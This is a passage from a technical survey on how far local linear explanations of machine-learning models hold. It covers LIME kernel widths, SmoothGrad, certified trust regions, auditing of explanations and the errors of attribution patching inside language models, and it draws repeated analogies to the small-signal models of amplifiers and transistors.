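The difference is clearer if the inputs centre on 1.5 V, where the amplifier is already clipping. The tangent there has a slope of 0, but the equivalent gain for Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1 V is 0.30.

| Input | True output | Tangent at 1.5 V | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 V | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 V | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 V | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
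| 0.5 V | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 V | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

The tangent is exact until the input falls to 1 V, but it doesn't show that the output will drop. The fitted line shows that the output depends on the input, but both its slope and its output are wrong at 1.5 V, because a least-squares line passes through the average output of all the samples, including some below 1 V.

### Why the fitted slope is an average slope

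The equivalent gains in these examples are equal to the probability that the input falls between −1 and 1 V. This follows from Stein's lemma, which holds for Gaussian inputs and can be derived in a few lines. If p is the Gaussian density with mean m and variance σ², its derivative is

p′(x) = −[(x − m)/σ²] · p(x)

The covariance of x and f(x) is the average of (x − m)·f(x), so

equivalent gain = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − m) f(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx

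The middle step substitutes the formula for p′. The last step integrates by parts, and the boundary term vanishes because p shrinks much faster than any ordinary f grows. The final integral is the average of f′ over the input distribution, so the slope of the best-fitting line is the average tangent slope. The clipping amplifier's slope is 1 inside its linear range and 0 outside, so its average slope is the probability that an input falls inside that range.

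The average slope can also be steeper than the tangent at the centre. A bipolar transistor's slope grows exponentially with its base voltage. Its equivalent gain is 2% above the transconductance for a Gaussian signal of 5 mV, and 65% above for one of 25 mV.

With many inputs, the same argument gives

Σ⁻¹ · cov(x, f(x)) = average of ∇f(x)

where Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix. *Stochastic Linearization of Multivariate Nonlinearities* (2018) extends the engineering method to devices with several inputs, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply the lemma to the Jacobian lens, which averages a language model's Jacobians over many prompts.

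If the inputs aren't Gaussian, the slope of the best-fitting line need not equal the average slope. For inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2 V, the clipping amplifier's average slope is 0.50, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.69. Yan and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap, which depends on how the distribution's density differs from a Gaussian's.

Functions with jumps are another exception. A device that outputs 1 for any positive input and −1 for any negative one has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. Averaging its slopes at random inputs therefore gives zero, but the best-fitting line at σ = 1 has a slope of 0.80. Demir and Björnson recover this value by treating the jump as an infinitely steep slope. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, consist entirely of flat pieces and jumps, so their tangents are almost always flat and only a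 fitted line can show a trend.

### Fitted slopes do not multiply

Tangent slopes multiply from one stage to the next, as Jacobians do. In *Structure Discrimination in Block-Oriented Models Using Linear Approximations* (2015), Schoukens, Pintelon and colleagues warn that the slopes of lines fitted to samples don't multiply this way.

For example, suppose one stage cubes its input and the next takes the cube root, so the output always equals the original input. For Gaussian inputs with σ = 1, the best-fitting slope is 3 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second, given the signals it receives. Their product is 0.6, but the slope of the whole is 1. The tangents at an input of 1 have slopes of 3 and ⅓, which multiply to the correct value of 1.

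Fitting a line to each stage separately is inaccurate because the distortion from one stage carries information that the next stage can use. Signals also stop being Gaussian after passing through a nonlinear device, so Stein's lemma no longer holds exactly for later stages. Sawaragi and Sugai (1961), in *Accuracy Considerations of the Equivalent Linearization Technique*, examined this inaccuracy in control systems, where the signal repeatedly returns to the same nonlinear device. Anyone fitting lines to a neural network has the same problem, and so should fit all the layers of interest together instead of one at a time.

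Schoukens and colleagues prove that, as the signals shrink, the fitted slope approaches the tangent's slope wherever the function is smooth, and that the slopes then multiply correctly. At a corner, if the signals are symmetrical around it, the fitted slope approaches the average of the slopes on the two sides.

### How LIME fits its line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has four steps:

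1. **Perturb.** The program makes many altered copies of the input. For text, it deletes random words. For an image, it groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels and turns random patches grey.
2. **Query.** It runs the model on every copy and records the output, such as the probability of a certain class.
3. **Weight.** It gives copies that are closer to the original more weight.
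4. **Fit.** It describes each copy by a list of ones and zeros, for the words or patches it kept and removed, and finds the linear function with the smallest weighted squared error. To keep the explanation short, it first selects a limited number of words or patches.

The coefficient of a word then estimates how much its presence raises or lowers the output. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a pattern that wouldn't hold in other text. Finding this flaw required only a rough idea of which words mattered, not accurate slopes.

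The weight in step 3 is

weight = exp(−distance² / width²)

where "width" is the kernel width, which sets how far the neighbourhood extends. Take a text of 20 different words, with the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros. Deleting one word gives a distance of 0.03, deleting 10 gives 0.29, and deleting 15 gives 0.5. With a kernel width of 0.25, these copies get weights of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.02. With a width of 0.5, they get 1.00, 0.71 and 0.37, so heavily cut texts have much more influence on the line.

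Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear for any line to be faithful, even near the input. They suggest estimating the fit's accuracy on the samples and showing that estimate to the user. They also note that the explanation can't capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches of the image won't reveal that the tone is responsible.

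### Switching a word off is not a small change

Narrowing the kernel does not turn LIME's line into a tangent, because the smallest change LIME can make is to delete one whole word. As the kernel narrows, each word's coefficient approaches the difference that deleting that word alone makes to the output.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains both "New" and "York", and 0 otherwise. For a text with both words, a very narrow kernel gives each word a coefficient of 1, because deleting either lowers the output from 1 to 0. If all four combinations of the two words count equally, each coefficient is 0.5, and the fitted line gives 0.75 for the original text instead of 1. The first pair of coefficients gives the effect of deleting one word from the complete text, and the second gives the average effect of a word with and without the other present, so neither pair describes the classifier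 better in general.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. A pixel's integrated gradient is the model's average slope with respect to that pixel along a straight path from a reference image to the original, multiplied by the change in the pixel. So LIME's coefficient for a patch reflects the model's behaviour over a large change, and the slope at the original image may contribute very little. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the coefficients when the number of samples is large, and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

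A very narrow kernel also requires many samples. If a program keeps or deletes each of 20 words with equal probability, only about one copy in 50,000 has at most one word missing, and a narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to these rare copies. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sample size that is enough for stable coefficients and grows as e^(4/width²). Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this sample size by about 160,000. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the formula shows why making LIME more local can make it less stable.

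### What happens when the model really is linear

For tables of numbers, LIME usually also divides the range of each feature into four bins and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input being explained. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) calculates the coefficients this produces when the model is linear. A linear model is a good test because its tangent is exact everywhere, so any distortion must come from LIME.

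Their formula amounts to

coefficient = slope × (average of the feature inside the bin − average outside it)

where both averages use LIME's weights. The coefficient is therefore zero for a feature that the model ignores, as it should be. For features that matter, the coefficient is proportional to the true slope, but the factor differs between features. In their example, the model is 10x₁ − 10x₂, so both features matter equally. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1.

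With a kernel width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient is zero, even though the feature has a slope of −10. This happens when the weighted samples centre on the middle of the bin, because the samples above and below the bin then cancel out and the average outside equals the average inside. For example, if a feature has a standard normal distribution and a value of 0.43, its bin runs from 0 to 0.67, and a width of 0.53 puts the weighted average almost exactly in the middle.

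At much smaller widths, nearly all the weight goes to samples in the input's own bins, which leaves almost no other samples for comparison, so the fit is just a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that the line generally doesn't match the model's output at the input itself, even with unlimited samples. They advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

Their analysis simplifies some of LIME's default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) covers the default version and again finds that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes. For models that divide the input space into boxes, such as decision trees, the paper finds artefacts that can make the explanation misleading.

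### Measured errors at different kernel widths

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) measured how LIME's accuracy depends on the kernel width. They explained predictions on five datasets, then tested each explanation on 50,000 new samples from around the input. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability for a neural network that classifies wines by 13 features. Like LIME, LEMON fits a straight line, but it draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood instead of weighting samples from a wider area. HF-LIME, the paper's own method, samples the same way as LEMON but allows the line to bend.

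| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

At a width of 0.1, which is within the network's small-signal range, a linear surrogate fits as well as a curved one, provided the samples are drawn from the right region. At larger widths the network's curvature matters, and LEMON's error rises well above HF-LIME's. Shrestha and colleagues say that LIME's default width is too large to be truly local.

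Curvature alone can't explain LIME's error of 0.811. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. A least-squares line does at least as well as the best constant on the distribution it is fitted to, so the test samples must have come from a different distribution. The likely reason is that LIME draws its samples from roughly the range of the training data, and weighting them can't add samples farther out, while the test samples spread as widely as the kernel.

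LIME's error doesn't always grow with the width. For a naive Bayes model of liver disease, it was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 but only 0.023 at 4.0. A small error may mean only that the model's output hardly varies among the samples, in which case a constant would fit equally well.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports a measure that takes this into account. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then ran LIME five times on each of 120 people, with 5,000 samples per run and LIME's binning switched off. The line accounted for 54.5% of the weighted variance in the forest's output for the median explanation, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. For comparison, the line fitted to the clipping amplifier accounts for 90% of the output's variance at σ = 1 and 79% at σ = 2.

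The importance rankings from two runs on the same person had a median correlation of 0.944, and the top three features were usually the same. So with enough samples, LIME can give a stable ranking from a line that fits rather poorly.

Patel also replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of 10 age bins before passing it to the forest, so small changes in age don't affect the output except at the edges of the bins. Binning typically changed LIME's coefficient for age by no more than a tenth of the difference between two ordinary runs. A line fitted over many bins averages out the steps, so it can't show whether the model responds to small changes.

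### Choosing the neighbourhood

Nobody has found a generally accepted way to set the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly nonlinear model calls for a narrow kernel, but that it is difficult or impossible to choose a reasonable width without knowing the shape of the model's decision surface. The width can't be tuned against known answers either, because the true local importance of each feature is unknown in real applications, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, sorts their problems into four groups, which are poor locality, low fidelity, instability and long computing times.

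An engineer choosing σ for the clipping amplifier can measure the signals it will receive. A single prediction may have no such set of signals, so the user has to decide which alternatives to the input are relevant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats locality as a modelling assumption rather than a purely geometric choice.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) makes this assumption an explicit part of the explanation. Its inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, and the user chooses a concentration c. The probability of a sample is proportional to exp(−c × number of changed features), so each feature changes independently with probability 1/(1 + e^c). With c = 0 every combination is equally likely, and with c = 2 each feature changes 12% of the time.

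They also require the line to give the model's exact output at the original input. LIME does not require this. In their tests, its line consistently missed that output, but the extra freedom sometimes gave it a lower average error over the samples. A user therefore has to choose between a line that is exact at one input and one with the smallest average error, as with the clipping amplifier at 1.5 V.

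Stating the distribution also makes a guarantee possible. If the line gives the same value for an input as for the original, the model's outputs for the two should also be close. Koriche and colleagues prove that, over all such inputs, the average squared difference from the model's original output is at most (1 + e^(−c))^k times the line's average squared error over the whole distribution, where k is the maximum number of features the explanation may use. For five features, this factor is 32 at c = 0 and 1.9 at c = 2. The result bounds an average over samples, whereas a certified region would limit the error at every input it contains.

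### Averaging gradients instead of fitting

*SmoothGrad* (2017) estimates the same quantity from gradients. Maps of an image classifier's gradient often look noisy because the slopes can change sharply over tiny distances. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the noise typically has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values.

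Noise of 10% is far too large to be a small-signal change. In a 784-pixel image, it moves the input a distance of about 2.8, thousands of times the median distance to a border between linear pieces in Lee and colleagues' handwritten-digit network. SmoothGrad at this noise level would therefore average the slopes of many linear pieces.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses Stein's lemma to prove that SmoothGrad and a simplified version of LIME converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows. This version of LIME draws Gaussian samples around the input and fits an ordinary least-squares line to them, without weights, bins or a limit on the number of features. In tests on three small networks with 2 to 15 inputs, the two explanations became nearly identical with about 100 samples.

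The result doesn't cover the usual use of LIME on text, which deletes words instead of adding Gaussian noise. It also requires a model without jumps, although Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function. For a random forest, whose output changes only in jumps, SmoothGrad would give zero for every feature, while the fitted line would not.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that both explanations change gradually as the input moves. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. The clipping amplifier's tangent slope drops from 1 to 0 when the input passes 1 V, whereas the average slope with σ = 1 is 0.68 at 0 V, 0.48 at 1 V and 0.16 at 2 V. More noise makes the explanation steadier without making the model smoother, because the averages for different inputs then include more of the same distant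 inputs.

### Which question each line answers

Suppose a credit model responds to income as the clipping amplifier responds to voltage, and an applicant's income corresponds to 1.5 V. The tangent there has zero slope, so it correctly predicts that a slightly higher or lower income would not change the applicant's score. But that zero is misleading for a regulator who wants to know how strongly the score depends on income among similar applicants, and the fitted line is the better guide.

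But the regulator's question has no definite answer until someone defines "similar". The slope fitted to samples around this applicant is 0.30 when their standard deviation is 1 and 0.02 when it is 0.25. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so a report of either slope should include the sampling distribution, just as a report of a clipping amplifier's gain should include the signal level.

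The user can't calculate the missing number from the tangent, because a slope of zero at 1.5 V contains no information about the corner at 1 V. The fitted slope doesn't determine the tangent either, since a perfectly straight model with a slope of 0.30 would give the same fit, yet its score would respond to even the smallest change in income. A stated distribution at least lets the user draw new samples and measure the error of both lines. If the distribution is narrow enough that the model's slope stays nearly constant across it, the two lines agree and either can replace the other.

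## How far from its input does a local explanation hold?

For signals of up to 5 mV at the base, the tangent approximation of a bipolar transistor predicts the change in current to within about 10%. This bound gives both a distance and a tolerance, and it covers every signal within that distance. Explanations of a model's predictions rarely come with either, although *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users of local surrogates describe the region where the surrogate is valid. Researchers have tried to find such regions by querying the model at many points and, more recently, by proof.

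### The largest cube around an example

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for a limit much like the designer's. They assume only that they can run the model on inputs of their choice. At each input they measure

fidelity = 1 − |model's output − explanation's output|

They then search for the largest cube, centred on the explained example, in which the fidelity never falls below a threshold. In their main experiments, the threshold is 0.75, so the explanation may be off by up to 0.25. Within the cube, all features may change at once, each by up to the half-width w.

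The program tests a cube with a fixed number of queries. If every query meets the threshold, it accepts the cube and tries a wider one, querying only the shell between the two. If any query fails, it tries a narrower cube. After ten rounds it reports the widest cube it has accepted.

The simplest of the three strategies for choosing queries draws points uniformly from the region. The second scatters some points and samples around each, using more starting points in each round. The third, an adaptive strategy, also starts with scattered points, but repeatedly drops the half with the best fidelity and uses its remaining queries to sample around the others. Uniform sampling worked well up to about 100 features, and the adaptive strategy did best at around 10,000.

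With Q uniform queries, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true lowest is at least

1 − exp(−Q·F)

where F is the fraction of the region in which the fidelity is that close to its lowest value. If F is 1%, then 1,000 queries will almost certainly find such a point. If F is one in a million, they will find one only about 0.1% of the time. Nobody knows F in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the queries themselves. The guarantee is therefore an estimate too, and if every query misses a small pocket of bad fidelity, the estimate of F will probably miss it as well.

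They also give a bound that does not use F but holds only in the limit of many queries. For 10,000 uniform queries on an artificial test function, this bound gives a probability of 0.998 with one feature and 0.07 with 10,000 features.

### Why samples miss the corners

The same test function shows that the trust region shrinks as the number of features grows. Near the example, the model in effect adds up its d features, and the explanation gives three quarters of the sum, so the error reaches the permitted 0.25 when the sum reaches ±1. In a cube of half-width w around the example, the error is largest at the two corners where every feature has moved by w in the same direction. The sum there is ±d·w, so the largest valid half-width is 1/d, which is 0.1 for 10 features and 0.0001 for 10,000.

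Random points almost never land near those corners. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the cube is ten times too wide, with a half-width of 0.001. The explanation is off by 2.5 at the worst corners but by about 0.01 at a typical random point, where the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Uniform sampling would therefore almost always accept this cube.

Yet the reported half-widths for 10,000 features are nearly correct: about 0.00006 with ten uniform queries and 0.00009 with 10,000 queries. The likely reason is a cautious search rule. When a point fails, the program limits later cubes to that point's smallest coordinate outside the cube already accepted. The smallest of 10,000 random coordinates is typically about a ten-thousandth of the cube's half-width, so a search that starts from a half-width near 1 will end near 0.0001 anyway. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average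 or largest coordinate instead, the reported widths were too large in high dimensions. The test is therefore weak evidence that the queries can find the worst error among thousands of features.

If the user knows a limit L on the model's slope, part of the region needs no queries. For an explanation that matches the model at the example, the error stays within the tolerance up to a distance of

tolerance / (size of the explanation's slope + L)

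This formula is pessimistic because it adds the two slopes even when they cancel. If a linear model has a slope of 1 and the explanation copies it exactly, the explanation holds everywhere, but the formula gives a distance of only 0.125 for a tolerance of 0.25.

### Trust regions on real data

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested image classifiers and two tabular datasets, including HELOC, which has 23 features describing credit applicants. They compared LIME with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. LIME's trust regions were typically much wider. But LIME may not match the model's output at the example itself, as SHAP usually does. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the example, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

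An experiment on reusing explanations gives a better idea of how wide the regions are. Dhurandhar and colleagues could cover the HELOC dataset with roughly a tenth as many LIME explanations as applicants, saving about 80% of the queries. However, they counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of the applicant's features, as ranked by LIME, fell inside the cube. When they required 80%, the cubes covered almost no other applicants. If every feature has to fall inside, then, each cube contained almost none of the nearly 7,000 applicants besides the one it was built for.

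### Boxes with a separate limit for each feature

A cube has the same width for every feature, so the most sensitive features limit its size. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) instead uses a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Anyone can easily check whether a new case lies within those limits.

The surrogate must be faithful in at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. The program tests a box by drawing random points from it, and accepts the box only if the surrogate is faithful at all of them. If the surrogate were unfaithful in more than 1% of the box, 459 random points would all pass less than 1% of the time. So about 459 points are enough for one test, whatever the number of features, but the program uses more because it tests many boxes.

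Finding a large box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even getting close to the largest box takes a number of queries that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their program therefore looks for a box that is large but may not be the largest. It first finds an interval for each feature with the others held fixed, then merges the features into larger groups, searching only within the limits it has already found.

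The table shows results for linear surrogates of a random forest. The typical side is the geometric mean of the box's sides, calculated from the reported volumes and expressed in standard deviations of the features.

| Dataset | Features | Typical side | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 2.2 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 3.0 | 52,000 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 2.6 | 75,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 3.6 | 70,000 |
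| Breast cancer | 30 | 5.0 | 245,000 |

These boxes are wide partly because the test counts a surrogate as faithful whenever it predicts the same class as the model, even if their confidence differs. A box can also span the whole range of a feature that barely matters, which makes the box much larger without showing how far the surrogate holds for the features that do matter.

The 99% guarantee doesn't rule out errors close to the input. With 30 features, an inner box half as wide in every direction fills only about a billionth of the full box. If the full box is centred on the input, the inner box is the part closest to it. The surrogate could be wrong throughout the inner box, and the full box would still almost certainly pass. The search makes this unlikely because it also samples boxes in which only a few features vary.

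A box's width can be evidence that an explanation is misleading. Havasi and colleagues compared a model that ignored a feature with one that used it, when the explanations for both gave that feature zero weight. Along that feature, the box was wide for the model that ignored it and much narrower for the model that used it.

### Wide neighbourhoods and simple models

The size of these regions is also evidence about the model itself. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a bound on a model's error on new data. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

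test error ≤ training error + error of the local explanations + ρ·C

C measures the complexity of the functions used as explanations. For linear functions it typically shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. The factor ρ grows as the neighbourhoods around the examples overlap less, from 1 if they all coincide to √m if none overlap.

In a simple setting, if each neighbourhood contains a fraction p of the data, ρ is 1/√p. With 10,000 examples and neighbourhoods that each contain 1% of them, ρ is 10 and the last term is about 0.1. If each neighbourhood contains only its own example, ρ is 100 and the last term is about 1, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

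If linear explanations fit a model well over wide neighbourhoods, its error on new data can't be much worse than its training error. Such a model can be approximated by a few linear pieces, so it has less capacity to memorise its training data. A model whose explanations fit only in tiny neighbourhoods might still do well on new data, because the result only sets an upper limit on the error.

A similar bound applies to the explanations themselves when a method fits all of them to one limited dataset. A narrow neighbourhood contains few examples, so a line fitted to them may fail on new ones nearby. In tests on tabular data, Li and colleagues found that widening the neighbourhoods steadily increased the explanations' error on the data used to fit them, but over some range reduced their error on new data.

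They warn that for images the neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which would make the bounds useless. The bounds also concern averages over many inputs, so they can't certify a particular explanation. Koriche and colleagues prove a bound for their linear explanations that holds for each individual input.

### Checking explanations from outside

The cube and box searches need unrestricted access to the model, which a rejected job applicant doesn't have. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that should agree with the model inside that region.

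To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. How hard they are to find depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of all cases that any explanation's region contains. If λ is one in a million, a sample of a million cases will contain, on average, one case from the smallest region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor may need grows roughly as 1/λ. Combining weak evidence from many explanations doesn't avoid this growth. They also describe an auditing method that succeeds with a number of cases growing at the same rate.

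In high dimensions λ can be tiny. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of slightly different sizes, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to a second class. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a ball as its region, then either it disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 for 10 features and one in 70 trillion for 30.

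The spheres are an artificial example, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure λ for real explanations. They argue that λ must be very small for images because each explanation is so specific to its image. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports their negative result for explanations that predict a single label throughout their region.

A company can therefore make its explanations both more accurate and harder to check by shrinking their regions. An explanation whose region contains only the applicant's own case is perfectly accurate but gives no information beyond the decision itself. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. If a regulator could choose the inputs, it could sample inside the region directly, and a small λ would no longer be an obstacle.

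### Proofs instead of samples

Even an auditor who can choose every query can't rule out all errors by testing. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves this for edits that remove a skill from a network. No deterministic procedure that sees only the network's outputs can show, with a finite number of queries, that the skill is gone throughout a region. Three extra ReLU neurons can add a narrow spike that is zero at every tested point, which leaves the outputs there unchanged. The same construction could hide an error in a local surrogate.

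In one of their examples, an edited network passed tests at 40,401 grid points even though the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide. They also found three such cases among 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs.

This result doesn't apply to random tests, but they support only statements about probability. Covering every point requires a verifier, a program that reads the weights and calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole region.

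Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this approach with sampling. They look for a small part of an image network that reproduces the whole network's output within a tolerance. Parts chosen by testing samples stayed within the tolerance throughout a small neighbourhood in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Those chosen with a verifier always did and were only slightly larger, but the average search took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a third of a second for sampling.

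Their verifier gives the full network and the chosen part the same input and bounds the difference between their outputs. A linear surrogate could replace the chosen part in this comparison. Entesari and Fazlyab's certified tangents already provide this kind of guarantee for small control networks.

### Certificates for language models

Uddin and colleagues also certified an edit that removes a skill from a small two-layer transformer with standard attention and normalisation. They proved that the skill stays absent when the token embeddings change by up to 0.0091. A search for failures first found one at a change of 0.03, so the true limit lies between these values. But replacing one token changes the embeddings by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified distance, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt. The certificate also covers only the effect of the edit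 and does not bound the error of a linear surrogate.

For larger models, researchers rely on samples. *LAMP* (2025) fits local linear surrogates to outputs from GPT, Gemini and Mistral models, and finds that they predict held-out outputs with small error. This measures the surrogates' fidelity but doesn't bound their error. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers sample-based certificates that work with any attribution method, and tests them on language and image tasks. These certificates cover whether a prediction stays the same, so they don't bound the error of a linear map either.

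A guarantee for a model's predictions doesn't extend to its explanations either. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) adapts Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to a task about how intensively Telegram content is forwarded. The model's explanations were harder to certify than its predictions, and their instability stayed at or above the permitted limit of 0.20 regardless of how much data was used to adapt it.

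### Where the two kinds of limit come from

The transistor's 5 mV limit follows from its exponential law, so it applies to every transistor that obeys that law. The derivation does not prove that a real device obeys the law.

A proof about a network uses its actual weights, so it applies to the network itself, apart from a small allowance for rounding. But each new model or region needs its own proof. Sampling takes less computation, but it leaves part of the region unchecked, and its result depends on how the samples are distributed.

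*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows why a slope is not enough without something like a device law. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. If we know only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one input is not informative, because a model with that gradient could still do almost anything a short distance away.

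Adding variables also increases a network analyst's work more than a circuit designer's. Ten times as many transistors need about ten times as many voltage checks, whereas the work of finding the largest box can grow exponentially with the number of features. Exact proofs also slow down quickly as networks grow. Uddin and colleagues' exact solver took 230 seconds to check a transformer with one attention head and a width of 8, and exceeded its 300-second limit at a width of 12.

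Only the random test of a single box needs the same number of points, about 459, for any number of features. A researcher could use it on a language model's embeddings and conclude that a linear surrogate is accurate for 99% of the changes within some range. But the changes that correspond to real word replacements make up almost none of that range's volume, so the surrogate could be inaccurate for all of them and still pass the test.

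## How large are first-order errors inside language models?

Engineers can check a small-signal model by simulating the full circuit. Interpretability researchers can similarly check attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if one part of a language model had a different activation. They change the activation, run the model and compare the result with the estimate. In tests from 2026, the errors ranged from a fraction of a percent to more than half of the largest effects, and in one model the estimates had no detectable relation to the true effects.

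### Exact effects and linear estimates

The method starts with two prompts that differ in a controlled way. A common test, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names, which changes the answer.

Activation patching measures how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes to that change. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the component's activation a with its value from the other prompt, a + δ, and lets the later layers respond. If M is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the right name, then

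effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This involves no approximation, but every component needs its own run, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and almost 460,000 MLP neurons. Attribution patching uses the tangent instead:

estimate = ∇M(a)·δ

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The operating point is the first prompt and its activations, and δ is the signal.

### The early rules of thumb

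Neel Nanda described the method in *Attribution Patching* (2023). He wrote that, as a rule of thumb, the method works well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for the whole residual stream, where the change is much larger.

*An Efficient and Scalable Method for Localizing LLM Behaviour to Components* (Kramár et al., 2024) identified two failures, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first one's score is higher by 6, so it receives 99.8% of the attention. The slope there is almost zero. If a patch lowers that score by 12, the tangent predicts that the weight falls by 0.03, but it actually falls by 0.995.

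The other failure is cancellation. A component can raise the output through one route and lower it through another. If the two effects are 10 and −9.5, the total is 0.5, and a 5% error in the first doubles the total or reduces it to zero.

Kramár and colleagues recalculated the attention weights instead of linearising them, and blocked the gradient one layer at a time so that routes with opposite effects would not always cancel out. In a later test on Pythia-410M, a small open model from EleutherAI, these changes reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%.

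### A score for each estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, carried out that test as part of a broader study of the errors. They begin with the Taylor expansion:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the straight path from a to a + δ. One extra backward pass computes Hδ without computing the whole Hessian. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 2.8 times as long with the quadratic term as without it.

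Dividing the quadratic term by the estimate gives a reliability score:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|

For a bipolar transistor, this score is v/(2V_T), which is 0.1 at the usual 5 mV limit. Zhang and Wang suggest checking components that score above 0.3, a score that a transistor would reach with a 15 mV signal at its base. Unlike the transistor's designer, a researcher has to compute a new score for each component and each pair of prompts.

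The score leaves out the remainder. At 25 mV the transistor's score is 0.5, while the actual error is 0.72 times the tangent's prediction.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of those with an error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. It follows that about 3% of the unflagged estimates did too, so a low score is better evidence that an error is below 50% than a high score is that it is above 50%.

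### Errors for the most important heads

Zhang and Wang then measured errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on IOI, factual completion and a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a sentence about a war with a year after the one in which it started. For the last two tasks, the second prompt was the first with one token replaced by a random one.

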